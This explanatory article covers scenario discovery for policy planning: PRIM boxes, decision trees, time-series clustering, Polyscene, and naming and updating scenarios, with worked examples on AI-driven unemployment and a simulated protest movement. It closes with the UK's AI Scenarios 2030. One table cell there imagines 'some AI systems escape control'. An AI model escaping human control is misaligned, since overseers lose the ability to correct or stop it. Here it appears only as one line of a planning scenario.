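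Barnett and colleagues intend the results as a starting point for discussion. One run takes a couple of days and costs $60 to $180, which is cheap compared with a policy trial. But the ministry couldn't reuse their list of actions, because the unemployment stories are about the media and the most often chosen remedies include not replacing journalists with AI. It would have to commission new stories about Closed Doors and Empty Offices, and ask school leavers and office workers what they would want the government to do.

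## How can thousands of simulation runs show what leads to an outcome?

In scenario discovery, analysts search a set of simulation runs for the input conditions that lead to an outcome of interest, and treat those conditions as a scenario. They look for simple ranges of inputs that contain most of the runs with that outcome and few others. Researchers at RAND developed the method in the 2000s. *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert, 2007) applied it to water management in California, and Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert described it more fully in 2010.

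In a workshop, by contrast, the group shortens its list of factors before anyone has calculated their consequences. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016) argue in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* that planners lose interesting combinations of factors this way. The ministry's workshop left public trust off its grid, but in a simulation the analysts could vary it along with the other factors and drop it only if it made little difference to the results.

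Suppose the ministry's model has five uncertain inputs: how long employers take to adopt AI (2 to 12 years), how many new jobs appear for every 100 lost (0 to 100), how generous benefits are, how much revenue comes from taxing AI profits, and how much people trust the state at the start. The analysts mark a run as unstable if Turchin's political stress index at least doubles. They could also group runs by how they unfold over time, but a threshold is simpler. The ministry's figures are again invented.

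### Choosing which runs to carry out

Trying six values for each input took 7,776 runs with five inputs, and would take more than 60 million with ten. Analysts therefore usually take a sample, often by Latin hypercube sampling. For 1,000 runs, it works like this:

1. Divide each input's range into 1,000 equal slices.
2. Pick one random value from each slice, which gives 1,000 values for every input.
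3. Shuffle each input's list of values separately.
4. Combine the first value on every list to make run 1, the second values to make run 2, and so on.

The 7,776 runs would include only six speeds of adoption, while these 1,000 runs include 1,000 speeds, spread evenly over the range. Combinations of values are less well covered. If the analysts divide each of the five ranges into quarters, the 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations of quarters contain about one run each on average, so the analysts could easily miss a danger that arises in only one combination. One remedy is adaptive sampling, which the planning-methods website Uncertain Futures describes. Analysts use the results of early runs to direct later ones towards the regions that look most interesting.

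### Peeling and pasting

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 runs turn out unstable. To find what they have in common, most analysts use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. It searches for a "box", a set of ranges such as "adoption takes less than six years and fewer than 45 new jobs appear for every 100 lost".

PRIM starts with a box that contains every run and peels away a thin slice at a time, typically 5% of the runs still in the box. A slice can come from the top or bottom of any input's range, so the ministry's five inputs give ten candidates. Under the simplest rule, PRIM removes the slice that leaves the highest share of unstable runs behind. These are four of the candidates for the first peel:

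| Slice of 50 runs | Unstable runs in the slice | Unstable share of the other 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest adoption | 1 | 20.9% |
| Most new jobs | 3 | 20.7% |
| Most generous benefits | 6 | 20.4% |
| Fastest adoption | 24 | 18.5% |

PRIM removes the runs with the slowest adoption and repeats the comparison with the remaining 950. After about 33 peels, about 180 runs are left. The software saves the box from each step so the analysts can choose among them.

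The simplest rule works badly when an input consists of categories, because PRIM then has to remove a whole category at once. Suppose the model also included three types of government, and one type accounted for 300 runs, 30 of them unstable. Removing all 300 would raise the unstable share to 24.3%, more than removing any thin slice would, but it would also discard 30 of the runs the ministry wants to explain. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen tested a rule that divides the improvement by the number of runs removed. This rule would instead remove the slice with the slowest adoption, which gains 0.019 percentage points per run, compared with 0.014 for the government type. The adjusted rule gave better descriptions in their tests on published cases.

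A series of small peels can also end at a box that no single peel improves, even though a better box exists elsewhere. Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, identify this as a weakness of PRIM. Pasting can undo some mistakes by moving the edges of the finished box outwards, as long as the share of unstable runs doesn't fall. For example, an early peel might remove the runs with generous benefits because most of them are stable. Once later peels have narrowed the box to fast adoption and few new jobs, runs with generous benefits might be as unstable as the rest, and pasting would restore them. In practice, pasting seems to matter little. Arzamasov and Böhm (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, compared PRIM with and without pasting on 33 test problems and found almost no difference.

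### Coverage, density and the number of conditions

Analysts judge a box by two shares:

**Coverage = runs of interest in the box ÷ all runs of interest**

**Density = runs of interest in the box ÷ all runs in the box**

The ministry's box of 180 runs contains 150 of the 200 unstable ones. Its coverage is 150/200, or 75%, and its density is 150/180, or 83%. Moving the edges of the box improves one measure at the expense of the other:

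| Box | Runs in the box | Unstable runs in the box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| Looser | 300 | 190 | 95% | 63% |
| Chosen | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| Tighter | 100 | 95 | 48% | 95% |

The looser box suits a ministry that mainly fears overlooking a danger, and the tighter one suits a ministry that wants a clear-cut case for testing an emergency plan. Fifty unstable runs lie outside the chosen box, perhaps because they have a different cause. The analysts can set aside the 180 runs in that box and apply PRIM to the other 820. If they find a second box of 40 runs, 30 of them unstable, the two boxes together have 90% coverage and 82% density. But people then have to understand and remember a second scenario.

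The third criterion is interpretability, or how easily people can understand and use the result. Ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, note that nobody has a direct measure of it, so analysts usually count the boxes and the inputs that each one limits. They cite the scenario planner Peter Schwartz, who recommends no more than three or four scenarios, each based on two or three uncertainties. No formula determines how much coverage or density to give up for a simpler box. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, therefore presents PRIM as an interactive tool that generates many boxes for the user to choose from.

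Boxes with many limits are also less trustworthy. Each extra limit leaves fewer runs, so chance has more influence on where the next edge falls. Limiting three inputs to half their range leaves about 125 of 1,000 runs in the box, while limiting ten leaves about one. In Arzamasov and Böhm's tests with 400 runs, PRIM limited nearly eight inputs on average. On problems that included irrelevant inputs, it limited about 2.8 more inputs than affected the outcome.

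Bryant and Lempert's 2010 data show how analysts deal with this. They studied a proposal for the United States to get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025, and looked for conditions that would make it unacceptably expensive. There were nine uncertain inputs and 882 runs, 89 of which were too costly. A tutorial, EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, repeats the analysis with newer software:

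| Box | Inputs limited | Runs in the box | Costly runs in the box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last box from peeling | 6 | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% |
| Earlier, larger box | 4 | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% |
| Larger box without its weakest limit | 3 | 95 | 68 | 76% | 72% |

The weakest limit was on the cost of making biofuel from plant fibre. It appeared in nine of the ten searches that the software repeated on random samples of the runs, but a significance test gave about a 16% chance that it was a fluke, so the analyst dropped it. The remaining three conditions form a memorable story: cheap biomass is scarce, the fallback supply is expensive, and drivers hardly cut back when fuel prices rise. This story accounts for 68 of the 89 costly runs. PRIM found no acceptable second box for the other 21, so no scenario covers them.

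### Decision trees and the 2026 benchmark

The main alternative to PRIM is Classification and Regression Trees (CART). CART divides the runs with a yes-or-no question about one input, such as "does adoption take less than six years?", then divides each group with another question, and so on. At every split it chooses the question that most reduces the mixture of outcomes within the groups. A common measure of this mixture is Gini impurity:

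**Gini impurity = 1 − Σ fᵢ²**

Here fᵢ is the share of runs with outcome i. The score for the ministry's whole ensemble is 1 − (0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.32. A group scores 0 if its runs are all unstable or all stable, so CART also divides up the stable futures, which the ministry doesn't need described. A single split can halve a group, so CART soon has few runs left to correct a poor early choice. PRIM removes only a few runs at a time, which is why its inventors called it patient.

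On Bryant and Lempert's data, CART produced eight boxes, three of which contained no costly runs. The best box had 61% coverage and 64% density. Adding the next best raised coverage to 83% but lowered density to 57%. PRIM's single box, with 76% coverage and 72% density, is easier to explain than the two CART boxes and contains fewer false alarms.

Earlier comparisons of such algorithms used different test cases, so their results are hard to combine. Ter Horst and colleagues therefore built a library of eight shapes, five in two dimensions and three in three, including a star, a wave and a saddle. Each dimension represents an input, and the points inside the shape are the runs of interest. The researchers know the correct shape, so they can check an algorithm's answer against it. They can also blur the edges, since real simulations rarely have sharp ones, and add irrelevant inputs until there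 are 30.

They demonstrated the approach on two of the flat shapes, a tilted rectangle and a barbell, with 10,000 points for each and moderately blurred edges. Both shapes are hard for PRIM and CART to fit because their boxes can't tilt. The third competing method, HHCART(D), is a decision tree that can also cut at an angle.

| Shape | Algorithm | Regions | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
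| Tilted rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Tilted rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Tilted rectangle | HHCART(D) | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | HHCART(D) | 1 | 88% | 79% |

Ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM still appears to be the best choice. This conclusion depends on PRIM's results being easier to interpret, since HHCART(D) slightly beat PRIM on both measures for the rectangle. A slanted cut in HHCART(D) combines several inputs, as in "0.6 times economic growth minus 0.4 times the fuel price plus 1.2 times investment risk is at most 2.5". Few ministers could use such a rule, and HHCART(D) needed four of them to describe the barbell. PRIM also let the researchers choose a box by hand from the whole series, which is an advantage in practice but makes the comparison less even.

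Analysts apply this method to models with many inputs, so two flat shapes are a small test of it. The results support using PRIM first, but they don't show which algorithm works best on a social model with 20 or 30 uncertain inputs.

### A stand-in for costly runs

The ministry's model might finish a run in a second, but a simulation with thousands of language-model agents can take hours or days. With few runs, PRIM soon has too little data. Arzamasov and Böhm give an example with 100 runs, nine of them of interest. They had set PRIM to stop shrinking the box at 20 runs, so at least 11 of the runs in the final box were not of interest, and its density could not exceed 45%.

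Their 2019 solution was to train a statistical model that imitates the simulation:

1. Carry out a few hundred real runs.
2. Train a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the outcome from the inputs.
3. Generate 100,000 new combinations of inputs and let the random forest predict the outcome of each.
4. Apply PRIM to these predictions.

They tried this on 32 mathematical functions and a simulation of an electricity grid, and repeated each experiment 50 times. With 400 real runs, the method found boxes about as good as those that conventional methods found with 1,600, which is 75% fewer runs on average. That figure is rough, because for most problems they tested only 400, 800 and 1,600 runs. The boxes also limited fewer irrelevant inputs. In a later version, *REDS* (2021), they tried other kinds of stand-in model and needed 50% to 75% fewer runs on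 average, depending on how they measured quality. The later method can also improve the analysis of somebody else's data when the simulation isn't available.

In the electricity example, PRIM did better with 200 random forest predictions than with the 400 real runs used to train the forest. This can happen because a real run only shows whether the outcome occurred, while the forest can estimate that a combination of inputs has, say, a 70% chance of producing it. But the forest can only learn from the runs it is trained on. If instability arises suddenly in a small set of input combinations that the first 400 runs missed, 100,000 predictions won't reveal it. The ministry should at least run the real simulation for a sample of points inside and outside the final box.

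The tests also showed how much a box depends on chance. When Arzamasov and Böhm drew two samples of 400 runs from the same problem, the two boxes PRIM found shared on average only 43% of the space they covered together. Using the stand-in raised this overlap to 51–53%. So even if the ministry's model were perfect, "less than six years" would be an approximate boundary, and officials shouldn't treat seven years as safe.

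### What a density of 83% means

Because the analysts set the inputs independently of one another, the box can show what causes an outcome within the model. If fast adoption and few new jobs nearly always end in instability, no hidden factor is producing both those conditions and the instability. Whether the same causes operate in the real world depends on how accurately the model represents it, which PRIM cannot check.

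The scores also depend on the threshold. Suppose the ministry counted a run as unstable when the stress index rose by half instead of doubling. If 400 runs qualified, including 175 of the 180 in the box, the same box would have 97% density but only 44% coverage. The scenario would still explain most of the severe crises but miss most of the moderate ones. Analysts should repeat the search with several thresholds and report which conditions keep appearing.

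The results also depend on the range set for each input, and Arzamasov and Böhm point out that analysts often choose these ranges somewhat arbitrarily. If the ministry allowed adoption to take up to 22 years instead of 12, and all the additional slow runs were stable, the unstable share of the ensemble would fall from 20% to 10%, even though the danger hadn't changed. The box's density would stay at 83%, because the box excludes slow adoption. But density can change if the ministry widens the range of an input that the box doesn't limit. If it doubled the range for benefits to include much more generous ones, and only a third of the new runs in the box were unstable, the density would fall to 58%.

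For the same reasons, neither the 20% nor the 83% is a real-world probability. Sampling treats every value in a range as equally likely and usually leaves out links between inputs, although rapid adoption may make it harder for new jobs to appear in time. To estimate a probability, the ministry would need to know how likely the conditions in the box are, and its economists disagree about that. If one group puts the chance at 10% and the other at 50%, and the runs inside and outside the box are otherwise representative, the probability of instability is about 14% for the first group and 45% for the second. Both groups can still agree on which conditions are dangerous in the model, and the ministry can start looking for policies that would work under those conditions, as analysts do in robust decision making.

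## How do groups of simulation runs become named scenarios?

Analysts can turn a large ensemble into a set of scenarios by grouping runs that unfold in a similar way, finding the inputs behind each group and writing a story for it. A single threshold isn't enough to form these groups because it doesn't show how a run unfolds. Suppose the ministry's stress index doubles in two runs. In one, it rises sharply in the second year and is back to normal by the fifth. In the other, it rises slowly for ten years and is still rising at the end. The ministry might respond to the first with emergency payments and to the second with a new tax system, but a threshold would put both runs in the same group. Analysts who looked only at the final year would miss the first crisis.

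Steinmann (2018), in *Behavior-Based Scenario Discovery*, gives the example of a flat line and a wave that rises and falls around it. The two have the same average but different highest values, and the result of comparing them at a single date depends on the date. Steinmann therefore groups runs by the shape of their curves, then searches for the inputs that lead to each group. Steinmann, Auping and Kwakkel (2020), in *Behavior-based scenario discovery using time series clustering*, develop this into a published method.

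### Comparing the shapes of curves

The usual algorithm is k-means, which Kilian and colleagues used to sort their pairs of AI developments. Here it sorts whole curves, so the centre of each group is also a curve, and the algorithm assigns each run to the group whose centre is nearest.

The result depends on what "nearest" means. Here are three invented runs of unemployment, in per cent:

| Run | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
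|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early peak | 5 | 12 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Late peak | 5 | 5 | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| No peak | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the analyst adds up the squared differences between runs for each year, the two runs with a peak are 98 apart (7² + 7²), but the run with the late peak is only 41 from the run with no peak (2² + 2² + 5² + 2² + 2²). By this measure, a run with a crisis is closer to a run without one than to a run with the same crisis a year earlier.

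Dynamic time warping (DTW) allows for such delays by stretching the curves in time. It can match one year of a run to several neighbouring years of another, as long as it uses every year and never goes backwards. To find the cheapest match, the computer works out C(i, j), the lowest cost of matching the first i years of run x to the first j years of run y:

**C(i, j) = (xᵢ − yⱼ)² + min{C(i−1, j−1), C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1)}**

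DTW matches the first year of the early-peak run to the first two years of the late-peak run, then matches peak to peak, so the total distance between them is 0. The late-peak run is still at a distance of 41 from the run with no peak, because stretching time can't flatten a peak.

However, DTW can treat a crisis in year two and one in year nine as identical, although the ministry would have seven more years to prepare for the second. Analysts can limit how far the curves may stretch, or use a measure that adds a penalty for stretching, such as move-split-merge, which *Soft-MSM* (Holder and Bagnall, 2026) adapts for machine learning. With a penalty of 1 for each stretch, the distance between the two peaks would be 2 instead of 0, and a longer delay would increase it.

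DTW is popular but has performed poorly with k-means. Holder, Middlehurst and Bagnall (2022), in *A Review and Evaluation of Elastic Distance Functions for Time Series Clustering*, tested nine such measures on a public archive of curves with known labels. With k-means, move-split-merge recovered the labels best. DTW did worse than a plain point-by-point comparison, and tuning only brought it level. One reason for DTW's poor result is that k-means averages the curves in a group. The average of the two peaks above is 5, 8.5, 8.5, 5, 5, a lower and longer hump that resembles neither. An averaging method designed for DTW helped, but not enough to beat the plain comparison. These tests didn't involve social simulations, so DTW may still work well there. The ministry should try at least two measures and check whether the same groups appear.

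Other settings also affect the groups. If analysts rescale each curve separately, a rise in unemployment to 8% can look the same as a rise to 20%. An unlucky choice of starting curves can produce poor groups. *On time series clustering with k-means* (Holder, Bagnall and Lines, 2024) describes a common remedy, which is to repeat the process with different starting curves and keep the tightest grouping. It also reports that published studies rarely use the same settings, which makes their results hard to compare.

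### A thousand runs of a protest movement

Steinmann, van der Zwet and Keijser (2024), in *Simulation-based generation and analysis of multidimensional future scenarios with time series clustering*, applied the method to a fictional protest movement, with funding from the Dutch national police. In their system dynamics model, a disturbance makes society tense and turns potential protesters into active ones. New protesters gain experience or drop out, and a large enough core of experienced protesters keeps people from leaving. Repression is meant to limit the harm from protests, but it also makes some of them violent. The researchers worked in six steps:

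1. They chose 1,000 combinations of values for 20 inputs by Latin hypercube sampling and ran the model once for each.
2. They recorded two outcomes over time, the number of protests and the number of experienced protesters, and put them on a common scale.
3. They sorted the runs into five groups using both outcomes at once, with k-means and DTW.
4. They used PRIM to find a box of input values for each group. They let it limit only four influential inputs, and took the first box with a density of 80% or, failing that, the densest one available.
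5. They ran the model again with new values from each box and compared the new curves with the old ones by eye.
6. They wrote a short story for each group, based on its curves, its box and the causal links in the model.

| Name | Runs | What happens | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | 314 | Protests surge, almost die out, then return at a similar level | 67% | 82% |
| Hidden Threat | 82 | Protests stay few but steady, with a large core of experienced protesters | 61% | 76% |
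| Intensity | 70 | The movement stays highly active, although its numbers rise and fall quickly | 51% | 27% |
| Indifference | 183 | After a small initial spike, the movement stays weak but doesn't collapse | 30% | 81% |
| Flickering | 351 | The movement repeatedly gains and loses momentum at a low level | 56% | 81% |

The Hidden Threat story shows how the researchers combined these elements. The curves showed few protests and many experienced protesters. In the box, new protesters hardly ever tired, and the core had to be large before it made people less likely to leave. They therefore described a hard core that keeps the movement alive and from which it could later escalate.

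Writing and naming the stories was the last step and the least systematic. Steinmann and colleagues found little guidance on how to write a story from simulated curves, and they don't know how a story's length, style or focus affects the decisions people make. They chose some of the names themselves and used AI to generate others from the stories.

Hidden Threat and Indifference have similar numbers of protests and differ mainly in how many experienced protesters they have, so an analyst who counted only protests might have merged the two scenarios.

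### How much the five stories explain

Only three of the five boxes reached the target density of 80%. Hidden Threat came close, but Intensity reached only 27%. About 36 of the roughly 130 runs in its box belong to the group. That is still well above Intensity's 7% share of all runs, but nearly three quarters of the runs that meet the story's conditions turn out differently.

The paper nevertheless describes the new curves as similar to the old ones for all five groups. If the new runs from the Intensity box behaved like the original ones, most of them should have followed another group's pattern. Comparing curves by eye was therefore a weak test. The researchers could have assigned each new run to its nearest group and counted how many landed in the right one.

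By contrast, the conditions in the box for Indifference usually lead to Indifference, but the box contains only 30% of the group's runs. The other 128 or so runs reached the same pattern from conditions outside the story, so a police force that watched only for the story's conditions would usually fail to anticipate Indifference.

Only about 550 of the 1,000 runs lie in their own group's box. Another 321 lie in no box, and the remaining 130 or so lie only in other groups' boxes. Steinmann and colleagues explain that the 321 runs lie outside the boxes because their inputs are hard to tell apart from those of other groups, not because they behave entirely differently. The five stories are therefore much better at describing how a movement might develop than at explaining why.

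The size of a group also does not measure how likely its scenario is. Flickering has five times as many runs as Intensity because more of the sampled input combinations produce it, and the researchers chose the input ranges partly for the interesting behaviour they produced. The researchers also describe the model as exploratory and not fully validated, so the study demonstrates a method and is not evidence about real protests.

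### How many scenarios to keep

Steinmann and colleagues chose five groups after trying different numbers and seeing how well the later steps worked. They also cite a recommendation of four to six. People may read three scenarios as high, medium and low, and seven is close to the limit of working memory. Among other uses of the method, the 2020 study kept six groups, and a later study by other researchers deliberately used three to represent high, moderate and low performance.

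Statistical measures can help. One that Steinmann's thesis recommends is the silhouette width, which compares a run's average distance from its own group (a) with its average distance from the nearest other group (b):

**Silhouette width = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b**

A run with a = 2 and b = 5 scores 0.6, while one with a = 4 and b = 5 scores 0.2 and is close to the boundary. Analysts can calculate the average score for three groups, four groups and so on, and look for the highest. But a high average only shows that the groups are well separated by the chosen measure. The highest average might come from two groups or twelve, neither of which would suit a planning meeting.

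There may also be more than one sensible way to group the runs. Holder and colleagues give the example of a dataset of hand movements, recorded as a man and a woman point either a gun or a finger. An algorithm could reasonably sort the recordings by action or by person. Similarly, the ministry could group its runs by the course of youth unemployment or of tax revenue, and the two groupings might have little in common.

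Planners can avoid clustering by dividing the runs according to the decisions they face. *Streamlining Energy Transition Scenarios to Key Policy Decisions* (Baader, Moret and colleagues, 2023) used a decision tree to reduce 1,000 runs of a global energy model to three storylines. The tree splits the runs first by how much heating runs on electricity, then by how much industry does. Ministers can understand these criteria immediately, and the tree shows what each choice would commit them to. But it shows trade-offs only among the outputs that the analysts selected. The three storylines also range from low to high use of renewable energy, the kind of ranking that the advice against using three scenarios is meant to prevent.

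Whatever the number, planners need to judge the set as a whole. Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario search*, look for sets that pass three tests:

- **Diversity:** the scenarios differ in kind.
- **Plausibility:** each of them could happen.
- **Comprehensiveness:** together they cover as much as possible of what could happen.

The protest scenarios do only moderately well on these tests. Intensity and Flickering differ mainly in the size of their swings, and their boxes overlap more than those of any other pair. Merging them would have left four scenarios that were more distinct from each other. The set is not fully comprehensive, because 321 runs fall outside every box. The scenarios' plausibility depends on the model, which nobody has compared with a real movement.

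The tests can also conflict. A search for the most diverse set tends to select extreme runs, while a search for typical ones may miss the dangers. *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* warns against sets that stay close to business as usual and sets that arbitrarily mix cautious and extreme scenarios. In *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016) also judge a scenario by whether it exposes a weakness in a proposed policy. By this criterion, the ministry should keep Closed Doors even if it contains few runs, because retraining dismissed workers would achieve almost nothing there.

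### Polyscene and one story for each outcome

A program called Polyscene, published in October 2026, builds these requirements into the search. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, have the analyst list the possible events, what must be true before each one and what it changes. The analyst also specifies the actors' aims, the organisation's concerns, the outcome it expects and the drivers, which are the factors that distinguish one future from another. The program then searches every chain of events up to a chosen length and returns one story for each combination of driver values it can reach. A story has to meet these conditions:

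- Each action serves the actor's aims or responds to another actor, and the events connect.
- No two facts in the story contradict each other.
- Something the organisation cares about has changed by the end.
- The outcome differs from the one the organisation expects.

In a simplified version of Shell's situation in 1972, 14 chains of up to three events are possible, including one in which nothing happens. Two of these chains meet the conditions. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel and the oil producers impose an embargo. In the other, the producers' cartel splits and the importing economy grows.

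Abdelwahed and colleagues also tested the program on past events. They described relations among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States as of 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. Polyscene returned eight outcomes, in which five of the 15 pairs went to war. By January 2026, three of those five pairs had fought (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, Iran and the United States), while none of the other ten had.

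This result is less impressive than it looks. Only seven pairs were tense or hostile at the start, and all three pairs that went to war were among them, so Polyscene only narrowed the list from seven to five. The researchers also built the model after the wars had happened, and they present the comparison as an illustration.

The stories were less accurate than the outcomes they led to. In the scenario with only a war between Iran and the United States, Iran strikes first, but in June 2025 the United States did. In Polyscene's results for the Suez Canal, container ships might divert around Africa because the canal is blocked, but the long diversion that began in December 2023 followed attacks on ships. Polyscene missed the factory stoppages of January 2024, which would have required more than five events. A company that had prepared only for a blocked canal might have been ready for the delay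 but not for the attacks that caused it.

Polyscene doesn't determine how many scenarios to keep. There are five conflict outcomes with four events, eight with five, nine with six and eleven with seven. Planners who can use only four or five scenarios would still have to choose among them. They would also have to add the future they expect, which the program excludes by design, because a policy should work in that future too.

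### What disappears in the condensing

K-means puts every run into some group, however poorly it fits, so a group's average can hide rare, extreme runs. Suppose unemployment reaches 30% in six runs of a 150-run group and peaks at 12% in the rest. The average peak is 12.7%, and a story based on that average would not reveal the six runs. Some dangers may not appear in the ensemble because, as *DataStorm-EM* (Azad, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) points out, even extremely large ensembles are sparse. The ministry should list its most extreme runs separately before it averages anything.

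A run halfway between Closed Doors and Empty Offices, in which companies both stop hiring beginners and cut some departments, has to go into one group or the other. Soft clustering, which Steinmann's thesis describes, instead gives each run a degree of membership in every group, such as 55% Closed Doors and 45% Empty Offices. If many runs are split this way, the ministry may need another scenario or a policy that works in both existing ones.

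A simulated country could spend five years in the Closed Doors scenario and then move into Empty Offices as companies start to cut experienced staff too. Clustering whole curves gives this run a single label, which hides the moment when a different policy becomes necessary. *Temporal Analysis of World Disaster Risk (2024)* suggests a way to report such changes. It groups countries by disaster risk and estimates the chance that a country will stay in its group or move to another within one, three or five years.

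The ministry could do something similar by dividing each run into five-year periods and grouping the periods. It might find that of 300 runs that begin in Closed Doors, 210 stay there, 60 move to Empty Offices and 30 move to Slow Mixing. These counts would show which changes the ministry should watch for, but it has to follow individual runs to get them. Ross tracked the share of runs in each state at five-year intervals, and those shares would stay the same if 60 runs moved from Closed Doors to Empty Offices and 60 moved back.

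### What a name adds

Names make scenarios easier to remember and discuss, but they can contain judgements that the simulation doesn't support. The runs in "Hidden Threat" show a small, steady movement with a loyal core. The word "threat" reflects the researchers' guess about what that core might do later. A police force could read the name as a reason for surveillance, while the movement's organisers might call the same runs "Loyal Core". The name "Indifference" suggests a motive, but the runs show only that few people join, which fear of repression could also explain.

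Steinmann and colleagues warn readers not to interpret the red and green in their charts as bad and good, but they give no similar warning about the scenario names. *An Adaptive, Data-Integrated Agent-Based Modeling Framework for Explainable and Contestable Policy Design (2025)* suggests plainer labels for groups of runs, such as "concentrated" and "dispersed", which are more neutral but harder to remember.

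The ministry faces the same choice with Slow Mixing, which it could also call "Breathing Space" or "Left Behind". It could show trade unions, employers and school leavers the curves and conditions without the name, and ask each group to suggest one. If the suggestions differ sharply in tone, the ministry should choose a neutral name that describes what happens.

### Keeping a named set current

A simulation changes when its builders add data, correct an error or include something they had left out, such as first-time jobseekers. Planners revise their scenarios too, as the British government did with its AI scenarios in 2026, but there seems to be no published procedure for deciding which names to keep when the simulation changes. Abdelwahed and colleagues emphasise that an analyst can rerun Polyscene whenever conditions change, but they give no rule for linking the new stories to the old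 ones. When Polyscene uses several processor threads, it can return a different story for the same outcome. Its users should therefore match scenarios by outcome, or they may give a new name to an outcome that hasn't changed.

For grouped runs, the ministry can borrow tools from research on clustering. It would first run the new model with the same 1,000 input combinations as before, setting any added input to the value that the old model implicitly assumed. Every run then has an old group and a new one. The results might look like this:

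| Old group | New group A | New group B | New group C | New group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed Doors (400 runs) | 210 | 20 | 150 | 20 |
| Empty Offices (250 runs) | 15 | 215 | 10 | 10 |
| Slow Mixing (350 runs) | 25 | 15 | 30 | 280 |

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one match that keeps the most runs together. Here it matches Closed Doors to A, Empty Offices to B and Slow Mixing to D, which accounts for 705 of the 1,000 runs and leaves C unmatched. Holder, Bagnall and Lines describe this algorithm as a way to match groups to known labels, but it works equally well for matching old groups to new ones.

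They also describe the adjusted Rand index, which measures how closely two groupings agree. It counts the pairs of runs that both groupings put together or both keep apart, then corrects for chance. A score of 1 means the groupings are identical, and a score near 0 means they agree no more than random ones would. The groupings in the table above score about 0.5.

That score means little without a comparison, because k-means can produce different groups from the same runs. The ministry should group the old runs again from new starting points and compare the result with the original grouping. If those two groupings also score about 0.5, the new model may not have caused the changes in the table.

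If the changes are real, the ministry can decide what to do with each name:

- **Keep** a name if most of the old group's runs stay together, they make up most of the new group, and the story is still true. Empty Offices and Slow Mixing pass the first two tests easily.
- **Split** a scenario if its runs divide into groups with different stories. New group C takes 150 of its 190 runs from Closed Doors. If companies in those runs start hiring beginners again after six years, the ministry could call the group "Doors Reopen" and keep the old name for A.
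- **Retire** a name if its runs scatter across several groups or its story no longer happens.

The table shows only which runs stay together, so the ministry has to check the story separately. All 250 runs of Empty Offices could remain in one group even if the affected towns recovered within a year in the new model. The name would then describe a crisis the simulation no longer produces.

The ministry should publish the reason for each change and never reuse a retired name for a different future. Officials may have written plans around the old Closed Doors scenario, and they need to know whether those plans still apply.

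## Which AI scenarios do governments and planners use now?

Several governments and policy institutes have published AI scenarios that run to about 2030. One of the fullest sets, the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), contains five scenarios, which the office wants all departments to use as a shared starting point. Other sets come from Canada, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and a Brussels think tank. The sets agree on many points, and a planner could easily mistake that agreement for evidence that the points are right.

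### From 32 combinations to five

The office built its first set in 2023 and published it in April 2025. More than 70 experts contributed to a mixture of workshops and morphological analysis:

1. The team chose five critical uncertainties: AI's capability, access to it, its safety, its adoption and geopolitics.
2. It described two extreme outcomes for each in 2030, which gave 2⁵, or 32, combinations.
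3. It compared every outcome with every other and removed implausible combinations, leaving 13.
4. Experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a narrative for each.

The vote eliminated eight futures that had passed the consistency check. The office also commissioned a study of public views on the scenarios and included the study in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*.

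The 2026 set has six uncertainties because the office separated job displacement from adoption. Firms can use AI widely without replacing many workers. Each uncertainty now has a scale from 1 to 5, which allows 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. The office didn't search through them all, but revised its earlier scenarios and gave each one new scores:

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
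|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score isn't always good. A 5 for access means that many companies and countries compete to build the most advanced AI and that everyone can afford it, while a 5 for job displacement means that AI mostly replaces workers. The narratives describe these worlds in 2030:

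| Scenario | Jobs | Trust | Security | Concentration of power | International relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Losses mostly among junior staff in a few sectors | Strong opposition to AI; fake media weaken trust in elections | Defences mostly keep pace with attackers | Freely available models catch up and prices fall | China narrows the American lead |
| Open Frontier | Layoffs in the most exposed sectors; many people move to worse-paid work | Divided opinion | Attackers outpace defenders, and some AI systems escape control | Many competitors, with China the main supplier outside the US and Europe | American and Chinese spheres of influence; frequent cyberattacks |
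| Augmented Growth | Stable unemployment and rising wages | Fairly high, thanks to better public services | AI mostly behaves as intended | Several American companies lead | Allies share safety standards but struggle to confirm compliance |
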